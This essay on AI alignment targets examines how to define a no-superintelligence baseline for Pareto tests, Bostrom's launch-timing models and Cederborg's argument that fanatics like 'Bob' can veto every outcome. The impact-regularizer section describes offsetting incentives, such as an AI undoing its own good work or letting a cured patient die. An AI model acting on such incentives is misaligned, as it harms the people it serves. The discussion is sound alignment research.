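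The usual definitions of superintelligence are too vague to specify a world without it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe it as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities and can bring about revolutionary advances across many sectors much faster than people could. The words "greatly" and "revolutionary" set no threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a doubt raised by Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that we cannot currently conceive of. This doubt is a more serious problem for a baseline than for warnings about the danger, because an AI cannot estimate how people would fare in a world with an unspecified limit on technology. It is a weak reason to dismiss the danger, since people can prepare for a threat that they cannot describe exactly.

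Suppose an AI slightly better than today's could double the healthy human lifespan. If that AI counts as ordinary, the longer lifespan is part of the baseline, and a superintelligence has to offer something more. If it counts as superintelligent, the longer lifespan is part of the gains, and a superintelligence could withhold most of those gains from Ben and still leave him better off than his baseline.

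Dalrymple uses a second phrase in *A list of core AI safety problems*, where the penalty for changing the course of events assumes a status quo in which "no powerful AI systems take any actions". That might exclude systems that companies already use. Designers could avoid both phrases by defining the baseline as a world in which AI never becomes more capable than the best systems available on a chosen date. The choice of date would be somewhat arbitrary, but the parties would know which world the AI had to improve on.

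### The low-bar effect

If a second baseline is no better than the first for anyone, every Pareto improvement on the first is also a Pareto improvement on the second. Lowering the baseline therefore never removes a Pareto improvement, but it can add some. In Ann and Ben's table, (22, 8) is worse for both of them than a future with ordinary AI, and it is a Pareto improvement only when the baseline includes rivals.

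Cederborg raised this problem in his reply to Dalrymple's clarification. He imagines that only two people's views count. Bob wants heretics to suffer and considers half of all people heretics. Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to go as well as possible on average. To satisfy both, an AI would have to make heretics' lives worse and everyone else's much better.

How much worse the heretics can fare depends on the baseline. Suppose the AI can raise the lives of non-heretics to 100 points. If everyone would have had 40 points without a superintelligence, Dave accepts the deal as long as heretics get more than −20, because the average is then above 40. If everyone would have had only 5 points, he accepts anything above −90 for the heretics. Including the heretics as parties to the bargain would protect them from scores below zero, but their minimum would still fall with the baseline,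 from 40 to 5.

The effect is strongest when the baseline includes a high chance of extinction. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* fears that powerful people will align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude forever. If extinction is nearly certain otherwise, and people consider servitude slightly better than death, even this future is a Pareto improvement.

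A good rule for dividing gains would reject a plan that only meets the minimums if a better one was available. The Nash solution in the last row of the table gives Ann and Ben 72 and 58, far above their minimums. Low minimums are more harmful when a person or company only has to show that its plan meets them. The winner of Dalrymple's lottery is in that position, because the winner may choose any improvement over the baseline. If Ann wins, she must leave Ben at least 10 points under the ordinary-AI baseline, but only 7 when the baseline includes rivals.

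### A baseline in which everyone dies

Nearly everyone alive today would eventually die in a world without superintelligence, most of them within several decades. Bostrom treats this as the central fact about the baseline. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

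In his simplest model, people choose between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

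(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's figures are averages over the whole population, but a Pareto improvement has to benefit each person. The next table applies his formulas to two invented people, an 80-year-old with 9 years left and a 20-year-old with 60. It shows the highest risk of immediate death at which each would still gain from a launch. The middle column discounts future years of life at 3% a year, so later years count for less, and assumes a constant death rate, as Bostrom does.

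| Person | Success gives 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted | Success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 99% | 78% | 69% |
| Average person | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 20-year-old | 96% | 34% | 25% |

With 1,400 undiscounted years at stake, age hardly matters, and the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old should both accept almost any risk. In the other two columns, a launch with a 50% risk of killing everyone is a gain for the 80-year-old and a loss for the 20-year-old, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour moving faster. Under the Pareto test, however, a benefit to the old cannot make up for a loss to the young.

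Bostrom remarks that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. An AI that is certain to kill 30% of people then gets the same score as one with a 30% chance of killing everyone. But the first fails the Pareto test if anyone can tell beforehand who the victims will be.

In Bostrom's second model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year that launch is delayed, while people continue to die from ordinary causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and the best strategy is often to develop AI quickly and then pause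 for months or a few years before deploying it. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighs the risk of launching AGI against the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more risk.

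A delay does not make the 80-year-old worse off than she would be in a world without superintelligence. If she dies before the launch, she has lived the same life she would have had in that world. A launch date that suits only the young can therefore pass the Pareto test while giving her nothing, so her objection has to be that the gains are divided unfairly.

The results also depend on what we assume the world without superintelligence would be like. Bostrom's figure of 40 years of remaining life roughly assumes that present conditions continue. If ordinary medicine could raise remaining life expectancy to 700 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom also considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without advanced AI. A 50-year delay would then cause no more deaths than a delay of less than 10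 years would at current rates. One commenter complained that he treats such advances as a side calculation instead of estimating how likely they are, although they may be the best alternative to superintelligence.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, measures their well-being instead of their preferences, and does not mention consent. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

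The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. In the surgery analogy, a planner would decide when to operate without considering the patient's wishes.

Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, though it might deserve some seats in a moral parliament. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but pointed out that concern for elderly parents favours moving sooner. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

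A Pareto test avoids part of this dispute because it can use each person's own values. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains why extinction is different from ordinary death for anyone who is not purely selfish. Having children who will outlive them partly protects people against the loss from their own deaths, but not if everyone dies. If the 80-year-old values her family's survival as much as another 100 years of her own life, her baseline is worth 109 years instead of 9, and an AI that would add 20 years raises the total to 129. The highest risk she should accept then falls from 69% to about 16%, which is below the 20-year-old's limit, so age is a poor guide to who would gain from a launch.

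The test does not address Häggström's point about consent. A patient may refuse an operation that would benefit her, and an AI that improves someone's life by that person's own standards has still acted without asking.

Bostrom's model also leaves out failures worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life is good, the highest acceptable risk for the average person would fall from 97% to about 49%. This is probably the most damaging omission for anyone using the model to set an acceptable risk, because the result depends heavily on how bad failure would be, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

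### People who exist in only one of the worlds

Bostrom and colleagues propose that everyone who is alive at the transition to superintelligence, or who could suffer from it, should share in the benefits. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she would bear some of the risk, fairness requires that she also get some of the benefits. Her baseline is easy to understand, though hard to estimate, because she exists whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

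Many future people in a world with superintelligence would not exist in the baseline, the world without it. Who is born depends on which couples meet and exactly when they conceive. A superintelligence would change so many lives that, before long, different people would be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem. In bargaining, the people who exist only in the world with the AI have no baseline life to compare with.

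Suppose Mia will be born in 2060 if someone builds the AI, with a life worth 5 points. If nobody does, Noah will be born instead, with a life worth 40. Designers could account for Mia and Noah in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

- They could count only people who already exist. Mia then has no protection of her own, and the AI may treat her as badly as existing people will tolerate.
- They could score non-existence as 0. Mia then gains 5 points, so the AI passes even though her life is barely worth living. If Noah is also a party, he loses 40 by never being born, and he could veto almost any action that affects who is born.
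- They could compare positions instead of individuals. The AI might have to ensure that the worst-off tenth of people born in 2060 do at least as well as the worst-off tenth would have done in the baseline. Mia's life would then count as a failure, which seems right. But this is no longer a Pareto improvement in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't compare anyone with himself or herself.

The third approach seems the most promising for future generations. Designers could combine it with an individual test for people alive when the AI starts to act.

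### Animals and digital minds

A hen alive today has a baseline, but people disagree about whether she should be a party to the bargain. If she is, the low-bar effect is especially strong, because an AI could improve on life in a crowded cage by making the cage slightly larger. Most hens that will be alive in ten years also raise the non-identity problem, because they will exist only if farmers breed them.

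Animals may gain even if they are not parties to the bargain, as long as people care about them. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about consumers and only a little about animals. In a poor economy, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. If the economy grows enough, ending factory farming costs so little that even slight concern for animals is enough for the planner to end it. A superintelligence could make the economy that rich, but the argument does not apply to animals that nobody cares about.

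Digital minds, if any have interests that matter morally, are harder to include because they are easy to copy. Bostrom and colleagues worry that if each copy had a vote, anyone who could pay for enough copies could outvote everyone else. Bargaining has the same weakness, since a million copies with the same preferences would contribute a million factors to the product in the Nash solution. One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is to split a person's vote with any mind he or she creates, which keeps the total number of votes constant. Designers could split bargaining weights in the same way.

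They could also fix the list of parties on the day the AI starts to act. This would prevent anyone from gaining power by making copies later, but it would leave out every digital mind created after that day. The choice among the four baselines also affects digital minds that already exist on that day. These minds would presumably continue to exist in a forecast with ordinary AI, but a strict ban might require people to switch them off.

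### What AI researchers mean by doing nothing

Researchers who study AI side effects have faced a smaller version of the same question. A robot that fetches a vase should not knock over the furniture on the way, so researchers reduce its reward according to how much the actual world differs from a baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes two common choices of baseline.

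- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the AI had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would now be in if the AI had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing.

Under the inaction baseline, an AI can have a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalised 0.5 points for the difference if the vase stays intact. Once it has collected its reward, the robot can avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. An AI that cured a patient could similarly have a reason to let her die afterwards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli discussed offsetting in 2020 and used the stepwise baseline to remove the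 incentive. Under that baseline, the robot isn't penalised for leaving the vase off the belt, because a vase that is already safe stays safe if the robot does nothing.

However, an AI should sometimes undo its own actions. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with a door that a robot opens on its way to the store. The robot should close the door to avoid harm later, but the stepwise baseline removes both the incentive to break the vase and the incentive to close the door. They suggest keeping the inaction baseline and using the reward to specify which effects are part of the task. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews another option, which compares the world with what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on. The comparison has to look far enough ahead to include delayed effects.

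Doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues noted in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that, under an inaction baseline, an AI is not penalized for harm that would also occur if it did nothing. For an AI driving a car, following the road would be a better default than leaving the controls alone, but it is difficult to define such a default for every task.

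A Pareto test sets a minimum for each person and has no penalty for exceeding it, so it does not create the incentive to offset. A cured patient is above her minimum and can stay there. The problem could return in Dalrymple's wider plan, which also penalises departures from the status quo. He recognised a related danger, that the AI might take control of irrelevant parts of the world to keep them on their predicted course. He proposes making the AI highly uncertain about what people will do, so that the best way to limit its effect on them is to leave them alone.

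The choice between a fixed and an updated baseline carries over to bargaining. Suppose a superintelligence has run the world's farms and hospitals for 30 years, and people have forgotten how to do without it. An updated baseline describes what would happen if the AI stopped now. Millions would die, so the AI could take away most of what it had given people and still leave them better off than the baseline. A baseline fixed at the start prevents this, because the AI has to compare people's lives with the lives they would have had if nobody had ever built it. But the AI would then have to estimate 30 years of history that never happened, including the lives of people who were never born.

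## Testing whether any outcome improves things for everyone

A baseline is only useful if some outcome is better than it for everyone. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone among billions of people. Most people would expect a superintelligence to improve things for everyone easily, since it could cure diseases and make everyone rich. If Cederborg is right, an AI that may only carry out Pareto improvements has no permitted actions.

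### People who can block everything

Cederborg first made the argument in his reply to Dalrymple. Gregg and Jeff both believe that heretics must be punished, but they disagree about who the heretics are, and between them they condemn everyone on Earth. If an outcome improves anyone's life, at least one of them considers that person a heretic and counts the outcome as a change for the worse. Outcomes that harm people fail because the victims object. Gregg and Jeff also reject outcomes that change nobody's life, because they refuse to accept a powerful AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics.

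A later version needs only one fanatic. Bob does not want an unethical AI to determine the fate of the world, and he considers any AI unethical if it could punish heretics but doesn't. He prefers a world without superintelligence to one run by such an AI, even though heretics go unpunished in both, because without superintelligence no AI has taken charge and failed in its duty to punish them.

The following invented scores show how Bob and a single heretic rule out everything.

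| Outcome | Bob | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a superintelligence (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| The AI helps everyone and punishes nobody | −10 | 50 |
| The same, with a lavish reward for Bob | −5 | 50 |
| The AI punishes heretics | 20 | −100 |
| The AI exists but never acts | −10 | 0 |

The argument has three premises:

- Nothing the AI could offer Bob would make up for what he objects to.
- Bob would still object after learning and reflecting more, since the AI would use extrapolated preferences.
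- At least one person whom Bob wants punished objects to being punished.

The third premise is hard to doubt. The first requires less than it seems to, because Bob's objection does not have to be infinitely strong. In the table, the reward is worth 5 points to him and the offence is worth minus 10. He could be persuaded to accept the offence if the AI could offer him something worth more than 10 points, but a man who has all the possessions he wants may not value anything else that highly.

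The argument also assumes that the test should treat Bob's wish about who runs the world the same way as the heretic's wish not to be hurt. Economists seldom have to decide whether to treat such wishes alike. Cederborg imagines an economist, Erik, who calls a new policy a Pareto improvement. If someone pointed out that the policy would disappoint people who want heretics to burn in hell, Erik would reply that satisfying them is not the job of economic policy. Ignoring such people does no harm in a debate about taxes, where they have little influence, but an AI that applied the Pareto test literally would give each of them a veto.

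### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubted that hostility alone would rule out every outcome, and gave an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake. One button produces up to twenty more cakes, and another produces torture. Each heretic's utility is the amount of cake he gets minus the amount of torture. The fanatic's utility is his own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the cake given to heretics.

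The commenter proposed giving eleven cakes to the fanatic and one to each heretic. Each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, so all ten people are better off. The commenter admitted that this isn't especially fair. The split can't be much more equal if everyone is to gain, because the fanatic only breaks even when the heretics get ten cakes between them.

Greater hostility would reduce the heretics' share, but not to zero. If each cake given to a heretic lowered the fanatic's utility by h units instead of one, he would accept the heretics getting up to 20/(1 + h) cakes. That is 10 cakes when h is 1 and about a fifth of a cake when h is 100. As long as the cakes can be cut into small enough pieces, some division always benefits everyone.

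But the example is much less reassuring if the fanatic cares more about torture than about cake. Suppose each unit of torture is worth 3 cakes to him, and he wins Dalrymple's lottery and may choose any Pareto improvement. Keeping all twenty cakes would give him 20 points. If he instead gives them all to the heretics and then tortures each heretic back down to the baseline, he gets 3 × 20 − 20 = 40 points. This passes the Pareto test because no one ends up worse off than at the start.

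### When two hostile people can both gain

In the cake example, only one side is hostile. The commenter suggested informally that some outcome will improve things for everyone as long as the potential gains from an agreement outweigh people's desire to reduce each other's utility. For two people who are hostile to each other, we can calculate this threshold exactly.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in the two people's own lives, measured from the baseline. Each person values his own gain minus h times the other's gain:

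U₁ = x₁ − h₁x₂

U₂ = x₂ − h₂x₁

If both of their lives improve, the first person approves only if x₁ > h₁x₂, and the second only if x₂ > h₂x₁. Substituting the second condition into the first gives x₁ > h₁h₂x₁, which is possible only if

h₁ × h₂ < 1

When the product is below 1, any division in which x₂/x₁ lies between h₂ and 1/h₁ benefits both. When it is above 1, they can agree only on outcomes that make both their lives worse.

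| h₁ | h₂ | Product | Changes in their own lives | Changes in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | +1 and +3 | +1 and +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1 and +1 | +0.5 and +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +100 and +15 | +25 and +5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No change benefits either without harming the other | |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 and −1 | +1 and +1 |

In the last row, each person loses one unit and is pleased that the other has lost one too. Each is "better off" by −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so an AI that aimed at Pareto improvements would have to hurt both of them. Dalrymple's second requirement is that the outcome also be an improvement from a depersonalized well-being perspective. This would rule out the last row, and then no outcome would pass both requirements.

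The third row shows that one person can be very hostile if the other is nearly indifferent. Crossing the line takes two people, so the fanatic in the cake example could not do it alone.

The commenter cited survey answers that give a rough idea of how large h is. Over 20% of respondents agreed that they would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked received two. If they meant it, −1 + 2h is at least 0, so their h towards that person is at least 0.5. Two enemies with h = 0.5 are still well below the threshold. More worryingly, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. If everyone's hell is equally bad, that implies an h of at least 1. Ticking a box on a survey has no consequences, so these figures probably exaggerate what people would really accept.

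With more than two people, the result depends on whether hostility adds up. Suppose that each of n people values his own gain minus h times the sum of everyone else's gains. Adding up all the utilities gives

(1 − (n − 1)h) × (the sum of the changes in people's own lives)

If h is larger than 1/(n − 1), everyone's utility can rise only if people's lives get worse on the whole. For eight billion people, that threshold is about one eight-billionth. If people instead compare themselves with the average of everyone else, the threshold is h = 1, whatever the population size. Many real people are also glad when others do well, which counteracts this effect.

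The commenter pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that most of them are below the line. This is good evidence about people who would set aside their hostility for a large enough gain. But Bob objects to an AI that fails in its duty, regardless of how much anyone gains, and he would object just as much if it produced a single cake.

### Whether reflection would remove the objection

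The commenter gave a 20% chance that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements, and thought this was already enough to justify more research on alignment targets. The commenter had three reasons for thinking it unlikely, and added that the figures were neither stable nor precise:

- There was a 20% chance that the objection would not survive extrapolation.
- There was a 50% chance that some Pareto improvements would not conflict with Bob's views at all.
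- There was an 80% chance that a parliament of extrapolated minds would find some ingenious solution.

If these were independent, the chance that all three fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%, so 20% makes sense only if they tend to fail together.

The commenter suggested that heresy might mean nothing to extrapolated people, who would know the truth about the universe. People's moral differences also seem to come largely from their experiences and knowledge, and extrapolation would remove many of them. Bob might object to a merciful AI only as a means to something else, since he would have no complaint about it if there were no heretics.

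Cederborg answered that Bob dislikes unethical rule in itself. He had argued similarly in the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that making fanatics forget that heretics exist would not help. Their belief that an AI must punish heretics is part of their morality, not a grudge against particular people.

He also argued that Bob's view is simple enough to be stable. Bob doesn't add up the AI's good and bad deeds, so nothing it does later can change his verdict, just as a murderer remains a murderer however well he behaves afterwards. Bob also doesn't have to be mistaken about any fact. If he discovered an objectively correct morality that differed from his own, he might just stop using the word "unethical" and say that he doesn't want to be ruled by an AI that conflicts with his values.

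If each person's reflection is independent of everyone else's, reflection would have to be almost perfectly reliable to remove every veto, which supports Cederborg's argument. If one person in a billion still objected as Bob does after reflection, the chance that a population of eight billion contains no such person would be about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. Even at one in ten billion, the chance would be only about 45%.

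The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that fanatics would change their minds independently of one another. If learning the truth would make anyone give up the wish to punish, it would do so for all of them, however many there were. The commenter's 20% is best read as an estimate of the probability that reflection works this way. It is difficult to see how anyone could test that before extrapolating real people. Designers who adjusted the method until Bob came out harmless would be rewriting his values, which Cederborg warns against.

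### Successor AIs and clever solutions

The commenter proposed two ways around Bob's objection. The AI could create another AI that cannot punish heretics and so has no duty to. Or it could create many AIs of roughly human ability, each of which would improve the world without determining its fate.

Cederborg replied that Bob would blame the first AI in both cases, because creating a successor that can't punish is morally the same as refusing to punish, and creating many weaker AIs is itself a decision about the fate of the world. A narrower version of the suggestion may answer this objection better. In Dalrymple's wider plan, people would use a contained system for limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and even Bob might not think that a water supply decides humanity's future. But a pivotal process is meant to end the danger from AI, and ending that danger does decide humanity's future.

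Cederborg said that a cleverer AI would only confirm that no outcome improves things for everyone. If Bob demands that the AI punish a man and the man refuses, no outcome satisfies both of them. The commenter observed that the number of possible actions is enormous, since a superintelligence might reach septillions of stars. That gives the AI more to offer people who would accept something in exchange for dropping a demand, but it does not help when two demands contradict each other.

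He also pointed out that the set of permitted actions is part of the AI's goal. Until the AI has worked out which actions are permitted, it has no goal that would lead it to look for loopholes. If the delegates could stretch the rules to get more options, those who represent fanatics could do the same to bring back punishments.

His claim that cleverness can't help is too strong in one respect, because two outcomes that fail separately can pass when a lottery combines them. In the table of Bob's scores, suppose that the AI punishes heretics with a probability of 25% and otherwise helps everyone and rewards Bob. The expected utilities are

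Bob: 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−5) = 1.25

Heretic: 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × 50 = 12.5

Both are above 0, so a lottery with a one-in-four chance of terrible punishment counts as a Pareto improvement in expectation. The lottery would not count as one if either man refused on principle to accept any such risk. A specifier who finds it monstrous to call this an improvement has to require that nobody falls below the baseline in any outcome of the lottery, and under that rule Cederborg's conclusion holds for these scores.

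### Changing the baseline

The commenter eventually agreed that the argument is "100% correct" for a no-superintelligence baseline. Bob thinks that building the AI is a disaster, so whatever it does afterwards will be worse for him than a world without it. The commenter then proposed a new baseline in which the AI already exists and does nothing. Bob could no longer object to the AI's existence, because it also exists in the baseline. He would also have to consider that if it did nothing, its makers or somebody else would probably try something different.

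Cederborg responded with Bob2, who agrees with Bob about everything except how to classify an AI that never acts. Bob2 does not consider such an AI a person, so he thinks it cannot neglect a duty. He accepts an AI that does nothing, but rejects any other outcome that spares heretics. One person like Bob2 is again enough to rule out every improvement. The commenter found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob and thought the new baseline was better, though it did not solve the problem. The new baseline removes one type of objection, but in a population of billions, designers would have to expect others they had not thought of.

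Making the baseline worse does not necessarily help either. It makes people who would suffer in the baseline easier to satisfy, but not people who approve of it. Cederborg imagines a baseline in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire for as long as possible. Even then, Gregg and Jeff reject every change, because relieving anyone would mean relieving someone whom one of them condemns.

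Cederborg's last example involves no hostility. Intef and Ahmose follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from the stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each considers an AI unethical if it can fulfill this duty and doesn't.

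Two men each demand that the AI rebuild a different temple from the same stones. The AI could easily satisfy either demand alone, and most people wouldn't mind which temple it rebuilt, but the same stones cannot be in both. Neither man cares how well the other's life goes, so h₁ and h₂ are both 0 and the condition for mutual gain is easily met. Still, no outcome improves things for everyone, because the two demands are incompatible and h measures only hostility to other people's gains. Passing the h₁ × h₂ test is therefore not enough to show that such an outcome exists.

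### Bob and Dave

If no outcome improves things for everyone, designers could still find Pareto improvements by leaving some people's views out. In Cederborg's example, only the views of Bob and the altruist Dave count, so every Pareto improvement makes life worse for the half of humanity whom Bob considers heretics.

To illustrate, let b be everyone's quality of life without a superintelligence. The AI can raise non-heretics to 100, and it puts heretics at H. Dave's gain is the rise in the average, (100 + H)/2 − b. If Bob's gain is the amount that heretics lose, b − H, both men gain whenever

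2b − 100 < H < b

The Nash bargaining solution puts H exactly halfway between these limits.

| Life without superintelligence | Range for heretics that both men accept | Nash solution for heretics |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 to 70 | 55 |
| 40 | −20 to 40 | 10 |
| 5 | −90 to 5 | −42.5 |

The Nash rule does not protect the heretics, because it divides gains only between the parties. In the last row, it selects an outcome in which the heretics' lives go from barely worth living to much worse than nothing, while Bob and Dave share the benefits fairly by the rule's standard.

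Dave accepts this because he cares only about the average. An altruist who gave priority to the worst off would refuse most of these deals, but then the heretics' safety would depend on whether such an altruist was a party. If the heretics are parties, H must be at least b. Bob requires H to be below b, so no outcome passes the test.

Cederborg expects something similar in any group small enough that some outcome would improve things for everyone in it. The people with the most influence would be those like Bob who can only just be bribed, and they would mainly demand control over the conditions in which others live. Many people outside the group might consider the result worse than extinction. This prediction about how such groups would bargain is unproven, and it depends on who is left out, since a group made up only of people like Dave would not need to bribe anyone.

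### What an AI with no permitted actions would do

Cederborg asked Dalrymple what would have happened if someone had successfully built an AI on definitions that left the set of Pareto improvements empty. The Pareto rule doesn't specify what to do in that case, so the answer depends on the AI's other instructions.

The safest response would be for the AI to do nothing. This would be a much milder failure, because nobody would suffer the punishments that fanatics could win under PCEV. But doing nothing is not a Pareto improvement either, and even Bob would be unhappy, because he never wanted anyone to build the AI. It would also leave the world unprotected from the next project, which might not have a Pareto rule.

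Dalrymple asked only for a process that comes "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, so an AI following his wording might look for the closest outcome, which requires measuring how far each one falls short. Suppose it chooses the outcome in which the largest loss to anyone is smallest. In the table of Bob's scores, that is helping everyone and rewarding Bob, because Bob loses only 5, whereas the heretic would lose 100 if heretics were punished.

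But utility has no natural scale. If we multiply all of Bob's scores by 100, he loses 500 when the AI spares heretics, and punishing them becomes the option with the smallest maximum loss. Unlike the Pareto test, any measure of a near miss based on the size of losses depends on the units, so changing the units can make the terrible choice rank above the harmless one.

Cederborg believes that if designers relax the rules until something close to a Pareto improvement passes, people like Bob will dominate the outcome, just as they dominate PCEV. The calculation shows one way this could happen, but not that it must, because a good method of comparing people's losses would limit Bob's scale.

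### Detecting an empty set before deployment

Designers can often find the problem without building anything. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* recommends assuming that engineers implement a proposed target perfectly, and then asking what would happen. Even if the AI understands everyone's preferences without error, Bob's and the heretic's still contradict each other, so better engineering will not help. This kind of analysis can prevent a disaster even if it never finds a good target, because it gives a project a reason to abandon a bad one. Cederborg wants researchers to do it now, since there may be little time for it later.

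If designers can write down the parties' utilities and the feasible outcomes, they can use a computer to check whether any outcome leaves every party at least as well off as the baseline. The program finds the smallest gain any party gets from each outcome, then looks for the outcome where that smallest gain is largest. If this largest value is negative, no such outcome exists. Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the value's sign.

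Sometimes a short proof can replace the search. If there are positive weights for the parties that make the weighted sum of their gains negative in every feasible outcome, no outcome can leave them all at or above the baseline. For the two hostile people, a weight of 1 for the first and h₁ for the second gives

(x₁ − h₁x₂) + h₁(x₂ − h₂x₁) = (1 − h₁h₂)x₁

When h₁h₂ is above 1, this is negative whenever the first person's life improves, so at least one of the two people must object. Reversing the roles shows the same for improvements to the second person's life.

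Both checks depend on knowing what people want. A survey of 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including somebody with a view that one person in a million holds. A survey that happens to include two people with incompatible demands can therefore show that the set is empty, but surveys can't show that it isn't. The designers of a power grid that affects twelve organisations could ask all of them, which is one reason to try the method there first.

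For a larger population, designers could have a contained system search for outcomes that improve things for everyone before it has any power to act, and instruct it, if it finds none, to report that and stop. They would then have to resist loosening the definitions until an outcome passed, which is easier if they have decided beforehand which preferences the test should count.

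## Deciding which preferences count

If Bob objects to any AI that spares heretics, and the heretics object to any AI that doesn't, a Pareto rule that counts both objections permits no AI at all. Designers can avoid this deadlock by ignoring some preferences, measuring something other than preferences, or no longer requiring everyone's agreement. Each remedy permits some outcomes but leaves somebody less protected.

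### Leaving out wishes about other people

Utilitarians faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because a theory that counts every preference has to count a sadist's. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our duties to others rest on general goodwill, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another. He still counted the sadist as a member of the moral community and excluded only his antisocial preferences.

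The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He called a preference personal if it concerns what the person holding it will have or do, and external if it concerns what other people will have or do. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer's wish in effect counts more than once. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences, whether kind or cruel, undermined the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive. Harsanyi later favoured excluding all external preferences too.

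Dworkin's argument is about adding up preferences. A Pareto test doesn't add them up, so the swimmers gain no extra weight from their admirers. An external preference matters in a Pareto test because it can block an outcome. This gives us good reason to leave out hostile external preferences, but much less reason to leave out kind ones.

Leaving out both would cause problems. Suppose that Rosa values her son Leo's life as much as her own, and Leo cares only about himself. An AI could improve Leo's life by 20 points by making Rosa's 2 points worse. Rosa considers this a gain of 18, so both are better off. If the AI ignores her love for Leo, it counts only her loss of 2 and may not act. Dave, the altruist who cares only about the average quality of people's lives, would have no preferences left to bargain with. Animals that are not parties to the bargain would lose their only protection, which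 is that some people care about them.

### Leaving out only the hostile wishes

A selective exclusion would count Rosa's love but not Bob's cruelty. The commenter who proposed the cake example suggested two versions. Before negotiation, designers could remove the delegates' desire for others to suffer, or they could leave it in and ignore it only when checking which outcomes are improvements. Under either version, people could still object to Dave cracking his knuckles, but not to Dave being happy. If Gregg only enjoys the sight of heretics burning, the AI could show him a convincing illusion.

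Cederborg replied that a wish can be harmful without mentioning harm. His example is George, who thinks it would be rather nice if heretics were in whatever situation George himself would most regret. A filter that looks for wishes about heretics' suffering would miss this one, because George describes the treatment entirely in terms of his own feelings. An illusion wouldn't satisfy him, since he wants heretics to actually be in that situation, not just to believe they are.

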